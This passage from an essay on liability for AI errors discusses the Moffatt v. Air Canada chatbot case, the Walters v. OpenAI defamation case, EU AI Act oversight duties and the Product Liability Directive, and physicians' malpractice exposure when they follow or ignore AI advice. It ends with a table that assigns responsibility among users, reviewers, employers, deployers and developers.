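In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. But it linked to a page where the airline said it did not accept requests after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and asked for a partial refund, which the airline refused.

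Air Canada's defence in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) resembled the argument for blaming only the user. The airline said that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot said and that Moffatt, the customer, could have found the right rule elsewhere on its website. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, rejected both points because the chatbot was part of the website and the airline hadn't explained why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal held that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages.

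Ruth also had a link in front of her, but she had asked a general AI system about another organisation's rule. If the ministry's own chatbot had told her three months, she would have had a much better excuse, even for repeating it to her brother. *Moffatt* is a small-claims decision that other courts don't have to follow, and the tribunal never learned what kind of chatbot it was. But the principle is sensible, because a company that answers questions about its own fares knows the right answer and can correct the chatbot once for all its customers.

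*Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a defamation case in Georgia, shows how much harder it can be to hold a developer liable. A journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely said that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement. The journalist was suspicious and established within 90 minutes that this was untrue. Walters sued OpenAI and lost for three separate reasons, described in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog:

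- A reasonable reader in the journalist's position, who had seen repeated warnings and knew that ChatGPT could invent things, would not have taken the output as fact.
- Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent, let alone that it had met the higher standard of fault that applies to public figures. The court said that treating every known risk of error as negligence would be strict liability.
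- He admitted that he had suffered no actual damage.

The ruling doesn't establish that a disclaimer always protects a developer, because this user knew a lot about ChatGPT, checked the claim and didn't publish it. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, points out that as AI systems become more trusted, people may treat their output as fact despite disclaimers, so courts may find it harder to assume that a reasonable user would doubt it. Another problem, raised on Goldman's blog, is that the court compared OpenAI's efforts with industry practice, which a company as large as OpenAI largely sets itself.

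If the journalist had published the accusation, Walters would have had a better chance of winning against the newspaper. A commentary from AEI (2025), an American think tank, calls this difference sound policy, because the ruling encourages developers to warn users and to reduce errors. The newspaper would deserve blame for printing an unchecked accusation. But adding a warning takes a developer very little effort, so if a rule rewards warnings as much as accuracy, developers may do more to warn users than to reduce errors.

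### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight only for high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Developers and the organisations that use these systems share this duty. A general chatbot that answers a question about passports would not normally count as high-risk, though some of the Act's other rules, such as those on transparency, cover more kinds of AI. *Article 14* of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stay aware of automation bias. When a system identifies somebody from a face or other biometric data, at least two competent people must usually confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it.

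Organisations that use a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. The article doesn't say that these people must have enough time, though someone with 12 hours of checking to do in eight arguably lacks the necessary support. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the Act for focusing on developers, because this doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. Making the clerk aware of automation bias wouldn't reduce the number of letters she has to check.

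None of these duties applies yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* describes an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 and extended the deadlines. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, the duties for organisations that use high-risk systems will start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for the systems covered by Annex I, which lists EU product-safety laws. The developers' duties start on the same dates.

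Compensation comes under a different law, the EU's new Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853), which covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product, so an injured person can claim compensation for a defect without proving that the manufacturer was negligent. A court can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

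Manufacturers can't use a contract or a disclaimer to exclude this liability. Courts may still consider warnings when deciding whether a product was defective, and may reduce compensation if the injured person was also at fault. So a user's failure to check would count against her but wouldn't automatically clear the developer.

The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial losses, so it wouldn't cover the cost of a missed flight. A patient harmed because an AI system gave the wrong dose might have a claim. But the directive's preamble says that information is not a product, so courts will have to decide whether a chatbot's false answer is a defect in the software or only false information.

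### When a doctor follows or ignores AI

A doctor is liable for malpractice if she gives worse care than a competent doctor would and this injures the patient. She can't defend herself just by saying that she followed the AI, and a patient who sues her must prove more than that she ignored it. *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019), by the American legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen, considers eight situations that differ in whether the AI recommended standard care, whether it was right and whether the doctor followed it.

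"Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence" (2019) considers eight scenarios, which differ in whether the AI recommends standard care, whether it is correct, and whether the doctor follows it. The paper concludes that the doctor would probably be liable in two of them, if she rejects a correct recommendation of standard care or follows an incorrect recommendation of something unusual. If she ignores a correct recommendation of something unusual, the patient is worse off, but she would probably not be liable because she did what most doctors would have done. This gives doctors a reason to use AI mainly to confirm what they were going to do anyway.

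The standard of care can change as medicine does. If most competent doctors come to consult an AI system on difficult cases, a patient could argue that a doctor who ignored it without stating a reason was negligent. Jurors may already think this way. In a 2021 experiment with 2,000 US adults, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer found that a doctor who accepted AI advice to give standard care reduced her risk of liability, but rejecting AI advice to give unusual care gave her no similar protection.

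The hospital in the opening example should therefore keep a record of its evidence for letting the AI's diagnosis stand, and of anything a doctor noticed that the system had missed. If the evidence was good and the doctor had no specific objection, the hospital and the doctor may not deserve blame, though the patient may still deserve compensation.

### Who should answer for what

It is fair to hold people responsible for what they could have known and changed, and several people can be at fault for the same error. In some places, the table assigns more responsibility than current law does, especially to developers.

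| Role | Should answer for | Has a good excuse if |
|---|---|---|
| User | Acting on an answer, or stating it as fact, without a check that suits the stakes | She couldn't check it and had no safer option, or it came from the organisation that sets the rule |
| Reviewer | Approving work without the check that her approval implies | She lacked the time or the sources to check it, and said so |
| Employer | Workloads, training, and procedures that show whether anyone is checking | An employee got round procedures that normally work |
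| Deployer, which offers an AI system to the public or its customers | Answers about its own products and rules, and errors that it knows about but hasn't fixed | It tested and monitored the system, and reasonable care would not have caught the error |
| Developer | Errors it could reasonably have prevented, and misleading claims about accuracy | It had reduced such errors as far as was reasonable and gave a specific warning against that use |

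Suppose one of the clerk's unchecked letters wrongly tells a customer that his policy doesn't cover a flood, and he pays for the repairs himself. The insurance company should compensate him, as Deloitte refunded part of its fee. The company deserves most of the blame because it set a workload that ruled out checking. The clerk deserves some blame if she never told anyone that she couldn't keep up, and much more if she had time to check that letter and didn't. If the developer sold the system with the claim that its letters needed no review, the company should be able to recover some of the compensation from the developer.
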